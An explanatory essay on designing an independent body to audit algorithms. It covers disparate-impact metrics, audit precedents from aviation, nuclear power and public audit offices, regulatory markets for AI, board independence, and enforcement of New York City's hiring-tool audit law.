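# Designing an Open and Independent Body for Auditing Algorithms

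## What an algorithm audit is and what would make an auditing body open

An algorithm audit is a structured examination of an automated system, or of the organisation behind it, that applies stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The systems range from software that screens job applicants or ranks social media posts to the most capable general-purpose AI models. The practice is young, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) traces much of the demand for it to cases such as that of COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was systemically biased against defendants of colour.

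An auditing body is an organisation that carries out or commissions audits. Designing one means deciding its legal form, what triggers an audit, who pays, who may act as an auditor, what auditors may see, what they publish and who checks their work.

### A hiring tool and the number 0.80

Suppose a program screens job applications and recommends 30% of the applicants from one group and 24% of those from another. An auditor divides the lower selection rate by the higher one:

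$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{24\%}{30\%} = 0.80$$

The best-known criterion for this figure is the "four-fifths rule" in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. Under the text in force at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a ratio above 0.80 that way. The invented tool's ratio is exactly 0.80.

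It would not take much to move it off. If each group had 100 applicants, one fewer recommendation in the second group would bring the ratio down to 0.77, and one more would raise it to 0.83. The guidelines allow for this: a large gap may not count where the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a small gap may count where it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The usual significance test is

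$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ the selection rate for both groups together. A value of 1.96 or more counts as significant. With 100 applicants in each group the tool's $z$ is about 0.96, which chance could easily produce. With 1,000 in each group it is about 3.0. The ratio is 0.80 both times.

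The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks good workers. A lottery would score close to 1.00 but be useless for hiring. Nor can the ratio alone identify the cause of a difference between groups, which could be, as in an example the guidelines mention, a special recruiting drive that brings in an unusual pool of applicants from one group.

A legal finding of discrimination requires still more. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact claim. The complainant must first show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity, and the impact ratio is evidence for part of this step. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can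 still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative that would do less harm.

The criterion is now in dispute. In the same opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unconstitutional, reasoning that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid statistical disparities. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them. The federal regulatory agenda, as the National Law Review describes it, projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and left other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact would remain after the guidelines were rescinded. An auditor who reports "0.80, pass" should therefore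 name the rule and give the date.

An audit's result can also depend on whether it pools all positions or tests each one separately. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics had screened all of them, using models that score how applicants play online games. Across the whole pool, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers tested each position that had enough data, 10.62% showed adverse impact on Black applicants after a statistical correction for running many tests at once (17.6% without it). About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to the positions in that 10.62%. Pooling can hide this because one job's disparity can offset another's. For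 example, a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses might look balanced overall. The true extent is probably larger, since some 60% of applicants did not state their race.

### Internal, contracted and third-party audits

In an internal audit, the company's own staff examine the system. In a contracted audit, an outside firm does so under an agreement with the company or one of its customers. A third-party audit is done by someone who neither builds nor uses the system and has no stake in the result. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that some people use "third party" more loosely, applying it even to consultants paid by the company being audited.

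The pymetrics models have been through something like all three. The company's own researchers published pooled selection rates and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Raji and colleagues criticise that arrangement, a "cooperative audit", because pymetrics helped to frame the questions. Bommasani and colleagues, whose agreement gave pymetrics no power to edit, restrict or veto the research, found the disparities by position.

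The first two teams may still have been right. Bommasani and colleagues got the same pooled result as the company, and a model can meet a constraint during training yet still produce a disparity among the people who later apply. The third team was free to choose its own question and asked a different one, but it could do the work only because pymetrics agreed to hand over the data.

Evaluations, certifications and inspections are related to audits but distinct from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation operating it. Computing the impact ratio is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when a qualified person compares the result with a criterion, checks the evidence behind it and reports a conclusion. A certification is a formal statement that a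 product or organisation meets a set of requirements. It may be based on an audit, but an audit can end without a certificate, or with a list of failures. An inspection is an official's visit or examination under public authority, such as a health inspector's check of a nursing home. It is often unannounced and often narrower than an audit. These categories can overlap, and Raji and colleagues count some public inspections as third-party audits.

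### The roles in an audit regime

Any audit regime has to fill six roles. A rule-maker sets the criteria. An auditor examines the system of the auditee, which is a company or public body. A payer funds the audit. An overseer checks that auditors are competent and honest. The user of the report may be a regulator, a court, an employer choosing software or an applicant whom the software rejected.

The roles in an audit, such as auditee, can be hard to assign. In the pymetrics case, the vendor trained the models, but each employer chose which of its current staff would serve as examples of success, decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data, and made the final choice of whom to interview. An audit of only the vendor or only one employer would miss some of what produces the outcome.

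It also matters whether one party holds several roles. Raji and colleagues argue that a third-party audit may work no differently from an internal one when the auditee selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope, controls access and has little obligation to act on the findings.

### Five meanings of "open"

People who ask for an open auditing body may want quite different things:

- Anyone qualified can become an auditor. Raji and colleagues want certification to extend to public interest groups, law firms and journalists, and they fault policy proposals of the time for confining access to academics.
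- Outsiders can request an audit. A rejected applicant or a trade union can bring a complaint, and the body has to consider it.
- Researchers can reach the system, with legal permission and a technical means of testing it.
- Affected people have a say in governance, for instance through seats on the board or a part in deciding which harms to examine. Companies that build policing software attend first to the police who buy it, Raji and colleagues observe, although the residents of the area may expect something else from it.
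- The public can read the results, at least in summary.

A body can have any one of these without the others. For example, a state inspectorate might publish every report but admit no outside auditors.

Confidentiality eventually becomes an obstacle to all five. Brundage and colleagues argue that the companies training the most capable models have good reason to keep many safety-relevant details confidential. Developers already withhold parts of their analysis of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons, because publishing them could help people get around the safeguards. For a hiring tool, the confidential information is more ordinary, mainly the vendor's methods and the applicants' personal data. Raji and colleagues are less willing to accept secrecy as a reason to keep auditors out. Every established audit scheme they surveyed gives auditors some access to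 confidential information, and they note that this access need not be direct or unlimited.

The two positions are closer than they look, because an audit does not require the public to see everything the auditor saw. Verma and colleagues define transparency as the availability of information about a system, and auditability as the capacity for independent and systematic assessment of it, which depends on such things as documentation, traceable data and access to logs. A system can therefore be auditable even if information about it is not public.

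The meanings of openness also conflict. Admitting more auditors makes it harder to grant them deep access, since each additional auditor could leak what the company showed them. It can also lower the quality of audits, because without common standards, auditees shop around for a lenient auditor, and a larger market gives them more choice.

An open complaints channel does not necessarily draw complaints from the people with the most at stake. Raji and colleagues cite research finding that people in low-income and minority communities were less likely to complain about street conditions through 311 lines, which US residents use to report problems to their city. Early complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, however, seemed, if anything, to be more common in minority neighbourhoods. Still, a body that audited only where it received many complaints could neglect the communities its openness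 was meant to serve.

Perhaps the most awkward conflict is between giving affected people a voice and keeping auditors independent. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes third-party auditors as independent entities that often represent an affected group, but such a group has a stake in the result. One solution is to let affected people influence which systems and harms are examined, and have auditors with no stake do the measuring and draw the conclusions. That would suit a large institution better than a small campaign group, which may have nobody else to do the measuring.

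Publication also has drawbacks. If auditees know the exact tests in advance, they can tune a system to pass them. Readers may also overestimate what a clean report shows. Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the more limited job that auditors do. A published ratio of 0.90 for the pymetrics pool would have been accurate, but many readers would have taken it as clearing the system for every job.

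### The case for institutions that support outsiders

Raji and colleagues argue that requiring audits is unlikely, on its own, to make anyone accountable. Outsiders uncovered many of the most striking failures of automated systems. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested commercial face recognition but for years did not measure differences between demographic groups. It began to after *Gender Shades*, an outside audit of commercial face analysis, and found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Yet the laws and bills that Raji and colleagues reviewed mostly assumed that companies would audit themselves or hire someone to do it. Outsiders also worked at their own risk. New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch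 with legal action.

Their remedy comes from comparing audit schemes in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection. It has three parts, which Raji had already presented at Stanford in 2021. A national incident reporting system would collect complaints about algorithms, so that auditors could start with systems that draw repeated reports of harm. An independent oversight board would certify auditors, set standards for their work and discipline those who break the rules. The law would require companies to give certified auditors access to data and systems, and a regulator would arrange that access.

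The proposals address different failures: not knowing where to look, not knowing whom to trust, and not being able to see. The evidence for them is uneven and comes almost entirely from other industries, and Raji and colleagues call their own survey selective. They also examined the design features separately but concede that these may interact, so access, for example, might matter only when the auditor is also independent.

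## Legal forms an auditing body can take

Each of Raji and colleagues' three proposals needs an organisation to carry it out. The organisation's legal form determines where its authority comes from, what it can force an auditee to do and who can dismiss its leaders. Four of the forms compared here have been used for decades in other fields. The market of licensed auditors is still mostly a proposal, though some US states have begun to build one.

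| Form | Legal basis | What it can compel | Who governs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public audit office | Constitution or statute | Government records, but no change to a system | Members whom parliament chooses or nominates |
| Separate accident investigator | Statute | Evidence and testimony, but no action on its advice | Political appointees with fixed terms |
| Licensed private auditors | Government licence and a contract with the auditee | Whatever the licence allows | Each firm's own board |
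| Industry body | Membership agreement | Nothing by law | Executives of the member companies |
| Delegated review | Delegation from a regulator | Changes to a design before approval | The company, under the regulator's supervision |

### A public audit office

A public audit office examines how a government spends money and runs its operations, and reports to parliament. Each year, the Dutch office audits every ministry's annual report and assesses spending, operational management and policy results, according to *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit* (2021). Ministries use algorithms to carry out policy, so algorithms were already within the office's remit.

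The Netherlands Court of Audit lacked criteria for auditing algorithms because the government had no list of basic requirements for them, so in 2021 its auditors wrote one in consultation with government organisations. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), they chose nine systems in use at nine organisations, looking for high impact, high risk and a spread of policy fields. Some were simple, such as one that sends traffic fines to the right address. Others partly made decisions, for instance on housing benefit.

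Three of the nine algorithms met every requirement. The police did not check for bias in the system they used to forecast where and when incidents were likely. Six organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The office responsible for identity documents could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. Like the migration directorate, it had outsourced the system without agreeing with the supplier on who was responsible for what.

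The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms, and the bodies it audited could not decline or choose a more lenient auditor. The findings went to parliament and the public on the same day, but the court could not order anyone to act on them. Although the state secretary for digitisation promised to work on the shortcomings, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the replies of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. The auditors could only urge the responsible minister to step in.

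Coverage was also thin. The office had examined only nine systems, and two years later it counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested, although the two exercises did not cover quite the same systems. About half of the 433 had no proper risk assessment and only 5% appeared in the official register, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

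In Michigan, for example, the records were held outside government. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS, which compared benefit claims with employers' filings and federal databases and sent questionnaires to the people it flagged. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that the state's Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 of the resulting fraud findings, and that 93% involved no fraud. A class action on behalf of about 3,000 claimants settled for $20 million in 2024.

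The Auditor General had trouble getting data from the agency. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe the episode in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, drawing on work by Escher, Banovic and Green. The agency relied on its software supplier, FAST Enterprises, to answer requests for data, and the data it handed over was not credible, complete or timely, which impeded later audits. A public auditor's authority over an agency is of limited use if the agency cannot get data out of its own system. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law require developers to share information with whoever audits a deployed system. The Dutch auditors preferred to use the purchase contract, and recommended that agencies document their agreements with suppliers and monitor whether suppliers comply.

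A public audit office is also limited to auditing government. It could examine a tax authority's algorithm, but auditing a private employer's hiring tool would require a new mandate or a different body.

### An accident investigator separate from the regulator

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator's own rules or inspections contributed to a crash. The president, with the Senate's consent, appoints its five members for five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party.

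The Board can subpoena documents and witnesses, take charge of wreckage, and test parts. It cannot write rules, impose fines or ground an aircraft. The Department of Transportation must reply in writing to the Board's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any it refuses to adopt.

The Board gets help more easily because it has so little power. Its accident reports are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, so a manufacturer can help establish the cause without the report being used against it in those suits. Manufacturers and airlines routinely lend engineers to the fact-finding. They bring expertise that the Board could never afford to keep on staff, but the Board must then rely on people whose employers have the most to lose from its findings.

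The National Transportation Safety Board cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations, and the effect is clearest on the railways. After a head-on collision at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the Board recommended automatic controls that stop a train when its crew fails to, and it repeated the advice for decades. Congress required such controls only in 2008, weeks after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, and the railways did not finish installing them until the end of 2020.

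Accidents involving algorithms are also harder to detect than crashes. Each of Michigan's false fraud findings looked like one person's dispute with a benefits office, and the pattern became visible only when someone reviewed thousands of them together. An investigator of algorithms would therefore depend on something like the national incident reporting system that Raji and colleagues propose.

### A market of licensed private auditors

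Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI directly, and that companies regulating themselves lack the democratic authority to decide what is safe enough. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, an AI company that their proposed market would regulate.

In one model, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. It then requires every AI company in the field to buy regulatory services from one of them. The private regulators choose their own methods and compete on cost and efficiency. The government measures the results and can suspend or revoke a licence. Besides auditing, the private regulators could impose requirements and collect fines.

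For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. A private regulator might require data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot risky driving before it causes a crash. If the cars it oversaw crashed too often, the regulator could lose its licence, even if its paperwork looked thorough.

Under this design, countries would also not have to agree on methods. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of face recognition. Regulators 1 to 3 check the training data, 4 to 6 run statistical tests on the system in use, and 7 convenes human panels to judge test cases. A country that distrusted panels could license 1 to 6, and one that distrusted checks on training data could license 4 to 7. A company that hired regulator 4 could then sell in both countries, although each might still set its own targets.

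The independent verification organisation (IVO) is a similar but more limited form. Kalkar and colleagues describe it as a licensed, expert body that assesses whether an AI system meets specified criteria but has no say over which risks deserve regulation. Fathom, the best-known promoter of IVOs, sponsored California's IVO bill, which the legislature passed (Fathom, 2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in September.

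Auditors who compete for customers may compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a private regulator that wants a company's business might help it "cheat on government goals". They reply that regulators would not compete on quality, because the licence fixes it. They add that rivals would have a reason to expose each other's cheating, and that a government could watch five or ten regulators more closely than a thousand companies.

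This answer is only as good as the government's measurements. Accidents are frequent, and their rates are public and hard to fake. But Hadfield and Clark also apply the licensing model to a rare disaster, the misuse of advanced AI to make biological weapons. Licences would go to testing firms whose work justifies "high confidence" that attackers could not get such help from the AI, and a group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence. The experts would be judging methods, so if the accepted tests were too easy, no statistic would reveal it, and the problem might go unnoticed until an attack.

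A competitive market of regulators also needs enough customers. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could not sustain one, and the most advanced AI comes from a small number of companies. To keep the market competitive, they also want companies to be able to switch regulators with relative ease, but this would let a company leave a strict regulator as easily as an expensive one. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets mathematically, raises doubts about whether new private regulators could avoid being bought by the AI companies they were meant to oversee.

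A common worry about this model is that it would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies, private firms that graded the riskiness of securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank denied the top grade by one agency could try another, and that securities built on risky mortgages received the top grade. Hadfield and Clark attribute the failure to a lack of supervision, because the law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors and no government body formally oversaw them. This defence of the model is fair, but it means that the market needs a committed, technically able government, and the lack of one was the reason for proposing the market. Hadfield and Clark say explicitly that their model cannot supply political will.

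### A body run by the industry

US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They understood that a serious accident at any one plant could close all the others. INPO is a private non-profit. Every operator of a US nuclear power plant belongs to it, and executives from these companies make up its board.

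About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other plants spends a couple of weeks at each plant. The team watches people work and compares what it finds with standards that go beyond the legal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it discloses them at a closed meeting of the industry's chief executives, where a poor grade embarrasses the plant's leaders in front of the people whose opinion matters most.

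Operators also face financial pressure. They insure their plants through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. INPO cannot fine anyone or shut down a reactor. Those powers remain with the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

INPO's defenders say that confidentiality gets it franker answers than an inspector would get. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from judging whether the system works. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold INPO safety reports from a campaign group that sought them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily.

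The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure, which worked best there after a public authority had forced the plant to close. INPO criticised the plant's management in private for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the company's full board of directors, and the top executives left in 1988.

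The conditions that helped INPO do not all carry over to AI either. Electricity companies in different regions mostly did not compete for customers in those years, so an engineer from one plant had little reason to want another's methods. AI developers compete closely, and a reviewer from one company would see another's trade secrets. Like the nuclear operators, AI developers fear that one company's disaster would bring restrictions on all of them. But that motive is weaker where the harm, such as biased screening of job applicants, never makes headlines.

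### Review by the company's own staff

Aviation regulators cannot employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and the people who understand a new design best usually work for its manufacturer. US law therefore allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to authorise a unit of the manufacturer's own employees to review and approve designs on its behalf. When Boeing was certifying the 737 MAX, its unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them.

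The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made this software considerably more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not find out. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

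Hadfield and Clark put much of the blame on the FAA. They write that its oversight was grossly underfunded and inadequate, and that government inspectors had repeatedly reported this before the crashes. Delegation itself tends to weaken oversight. Once the company's staff do most of the expert work, the regulator has less reason to hire experts and fewer chances to train them, so it gradually loses the ability to tell good work from bad.

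Congress tightened the system in December 2020, giving the FAA a say over individual members of these units and setting penalties for managers who pressured them. It did not abolish delegation, which would have required a public workforce that did not exist.

### Dividing the work between public and private bodies

Every form has failed somewhere, so these precedents don't settle who should audit AI. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compare nine existing regimes to look for a rule. Eight are American: aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

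They describe each industry by seven factors. Four concern the industry itself: how uncertain the risk is, how badly it could hurt third parties, how much the public cares, and how far a few firms dominate. The other three concern the audit: what it costs to verify a claim, how sensitive the information is, and how rare the necessary skills are. A factor scores 1, 2 or 3. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), a longer version of the same study, gives the averages:

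| Industry | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 |
| Aviation | 2.43 |
| Medical software | 2.29 |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 1.86 |
| Defence contractor cybersecurity | 1.86 |
| Credit ratings | 1.50 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 |

Going down this list, private firms do more of the auditing and public bodies do less. Stein and colleagues derive a three-step procedure from this pattern. A policymaker first asks whether the audit is critical, meaning that the risk is high or poorly understood, the checking is difficult, or the information is sensitive. If it is, the policymaker puts independence before efficiency. The policymaker then asks who has the staff, skills and access to handle the expected number of audits, and finally picks the type of auditor that fits both answers.

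For the most advanced AI, the procedure divides auditing between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, would test models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. These tests require auditors to look inside the model, and a leak could do harm. Private auditors under public supervision would examine company governance and most security arrangements, and could run standard tests that need only black-box access. In a country like the United States, the public body would need hundreds of auditing staff.

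Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works or establish what causes the pattern. They assume that a regime works when its auditors suit the conditions of its industry. But governments can audit nuclear plants closely without that auditing being the reason the plants are safe.

Two of the study's own cases fit the assumption badly. It ranks credit ratings near the bottom, as an activity that can safely be left to private firms, partly because it rates their potential harm as low. It took that estimate of harm from an entry in the UK's national risk register about a technical failure at a large retail bank, but failures in credit ratings helped cause a global financial crisis. Aviation ranks near the top, with high public involvement, yet much of the review of the 737 MAX took place inside Boeing. The study estimates that the FAA has 1,822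 auditing staff, of whom about 226 oversee manufacturers and the people and organisations that review on the agency's behalf. These figures are rough because the study divided each department's headcount evenly among its listed tasks.

The score for advanced AI is too imprecise to decide anything, since it ranges from 1.7, just above credit ratings, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. Some of the measurements behind the scores are also unreliable. The study measures public concern by counting Google News results, and "cyber security nuclear plant" returned 43 million while "cybersecurity power grid" returned 50,000. The public is unlikely to care 860 times as much about the cybersecurity of nuclear plants as about that of the power grid. The main text rates public concern about advanced AI as high on this measure, but the appendix rates it as medium, based on 6.5 million results.

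The staffing estimate has a similar weakness, since it scales each regulator's headcount to a US generative AI industry with revenue of $25 billion. The nuclear regulator's estimated 36 cybersecurity auditors become 1,250 to 2,000, mainly because the market for nuclear cybersecurity is tiny. If AI revenue quadrupled, the staffing estimate would too, even if the number of companies to audit stayed the same. Stein and colleagues call their figures rough and offer a second estimate based on individual tasks. In that estimate, expert attempts to get dangerous help from a single model might take 10 to 100 people a month if the risks prove critical. "Hundreds" is therefore plausible, but mostly because of this second estimate.

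The recommendation can be justified without the scores. Competition between auditors offers the least protection where a mistake would be catastrophic and outsiders could not detect a lenient test, and the regulatory market also looked weakest there. A public body has no customers to please, but it can still fail if it lacks money, skills or data, as the FAA and Michigan's Auditor General did, so public testing needs proper funding.

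Brundage and colleagues weigh the same considerations but favour private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, even for deep examinations of the leading developers. They doubt that governments alone can supply the expertise and speed. They would place a non-profit "auditor of auditors" above these auditors, modelled on the US body that supervises financial auditors, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Both camps want a public authority at the top. They disagree about whether it is easier to give a government the expertise or to make a private auditor independent, and the precedents include failures of both kinds.

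Some arrangements fall between public and private bodies. Stein and colleagues suggest teams that combine officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. They also suggest a pool of accredited specialists whom a public body could call on when its workload surges. It is important that the public body chooses which specialists to use.

### Who sits on the board

Whatever its form, an auditing body needs a board to set its priorities, approve its budget and appoint its head. The board is therefore the natural place for affected groups to have seats, provided its members stay out of individual audits.

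The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which clothing brands and trade unions signed after the Rana Plaza factory collapse of 2013, gave the two sides equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. This arrangement is harder to copy for algorithms, because some of the people they affect, such as rejected job applicants, have no union. Someone has to decide which organisations represent them, and a minister with that power could choose agreeable ones. Letting several outside bodies each name a member would reduce that risk.

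Industry experience poses the opposite problem, since many people with the relevant expertise also have a financial interest in the industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests requiring staff to sell their holdings, barring people who recently worked for leading AI developers from the board, and capping the share of staff with an industry background. Under these rules, someone who had just left a leading developer could still work for the body as a tester but could not immediately join its board. Brundage and colleagues would add a waiting period before auditors can move into industry, so that they are not seeking jobs there while they audit.

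Evaluators and developers have social and intellectual ties as well as financial ones. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing shared social circles and similar ideas about which AI risks matter. Selling shares does not remove these ties, which are perhaps the best argument for appointing board members from outside the field.

Fixed terms protect members only if nobody can easily end them early. Under Michigan's constitution, the legislature appoints the Auditor General for eight years and can remove one only for cause, by a two-thirds vote of both houses. Members of the Dutch audit office serve until retirement age, and only the country's Supreme Court can dismiss them. Private bodies can write similar protections into contracts. At the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about social media posts, a separate group of trustees with fixed terms must consent before a member's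 contract ends, as Kalkar and colleagues report. Renewable terms weaken all these protections because a member who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it, a problem that a single long term avoids.

Federal agencies in the United States have largely lost the usual legal protection for their independence. For ninety years, Congress could create expert agencies whose members the president could dismiss only for cause. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court overruled the precedent behind this practice in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board's statute still lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as the grounds for removal, but President Trump had dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before the ruling. A new auditing body would be unwise to rely on the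 possible argument that a board which only investigates and recommends wields too little executive power for the ruling to apply.

The ruling concerns the president's control of federal agencies, so other routes remain open. A state can protect its own auditors, as Michigan does. Congress could place the auditing body under its own authority, though the body could then report but not enforce. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the organisation that licenses auditors need not be governmental, and that a separate institution might avoid political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. However, a private charter does not guarantee independence from the president. The board that supervises US financial auditors is formally a non-profit corporation, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated its members as government officers and struck down part of their protection from removal,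 because Congress had given them government powers. A non-profit that wants a board beyond the president's reach would probably have to leave fines and other compulsory measures to a regulator.

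## What brings a system under audit

Even an auditing body with a sound legal form and a secure board needs something to trigger each audit. This can be a standing legal duty, a voluntary pledge, an incident, a regulator's order or a request from outsiders, and an organization that does not want to be audited can avoid each of these in a different way.

| Trigger | Example | Usual way to avoid it |
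|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | New York City's law on hiring tools | Decide that the definition does not cover the system |
| Pledge | Six AI companies' accord with the White House | Refuse to sign, or keep the promise on paper only |
| Incident | Investigations of air crashes | Fail to notice it, or argue that it does not qualify |
| Regulator's order | Expert reviews of British financial firms | Keep the regulator from learning of the problem |
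| Outside request | Health evaluations of US workplaces | Keep people from learning that the system exists |

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it. The law forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the department's *AEDT FAQ*.

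The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite that figure in a discrimination claim.

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) sets out three conditions a tool must meet before the law applies. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI; play a part in an employment decision, such as screening; and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The department's rules limit the last condition to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. The law therefore does not cover an employer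 that gives equal weight to the tool's score and an interview.

The employer makes this judgement itself. It does not have to file its reasoning with the city, or even disclose that it uses a tool it considers exempt. Groves (2024) notes in *Code & conduct*, an Ada Lovelace Institute report, that no known product fully replaced human hiring decisions, so coverage depends almost entirely on how the employer reads "substantially assist".

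The first version of the law put the duty on the vendors of these tools. Groves recounts that lawmakers moved it to employers after lobbying by major employers and vendors. This made the law much harder to enforce, because one vendor may supply hundreds of employers and knows far more than they do about how the tool works.

Few employers published audits under New York City's law. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found published results from five companies in the law's first weeks. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators later checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Groves could identify only about 20 employers in the city that had published an audit.

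An employer without a published audit has not necessarily broken the law. It may use no such tool, or it may have decided that its tool is exempt, and an outsider cannot tell these cases from a violation. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this uncertainty. The 18 reports, from about 5% of the employers checked, are therefore weak evidence of how many employers broke the law, but they show that the law produced very little public information.

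Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Publishing a low impact ratio could cost far more, since it would give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the first two years of enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city about the law, only three reached the right place. DCWP also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's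 auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article, also reports this comparison.

Applicants often do not know that software is screening them, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Complaints were therefore bound to be rare, and the employer that hides its tool most thoroughly is the least likely to attract one. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

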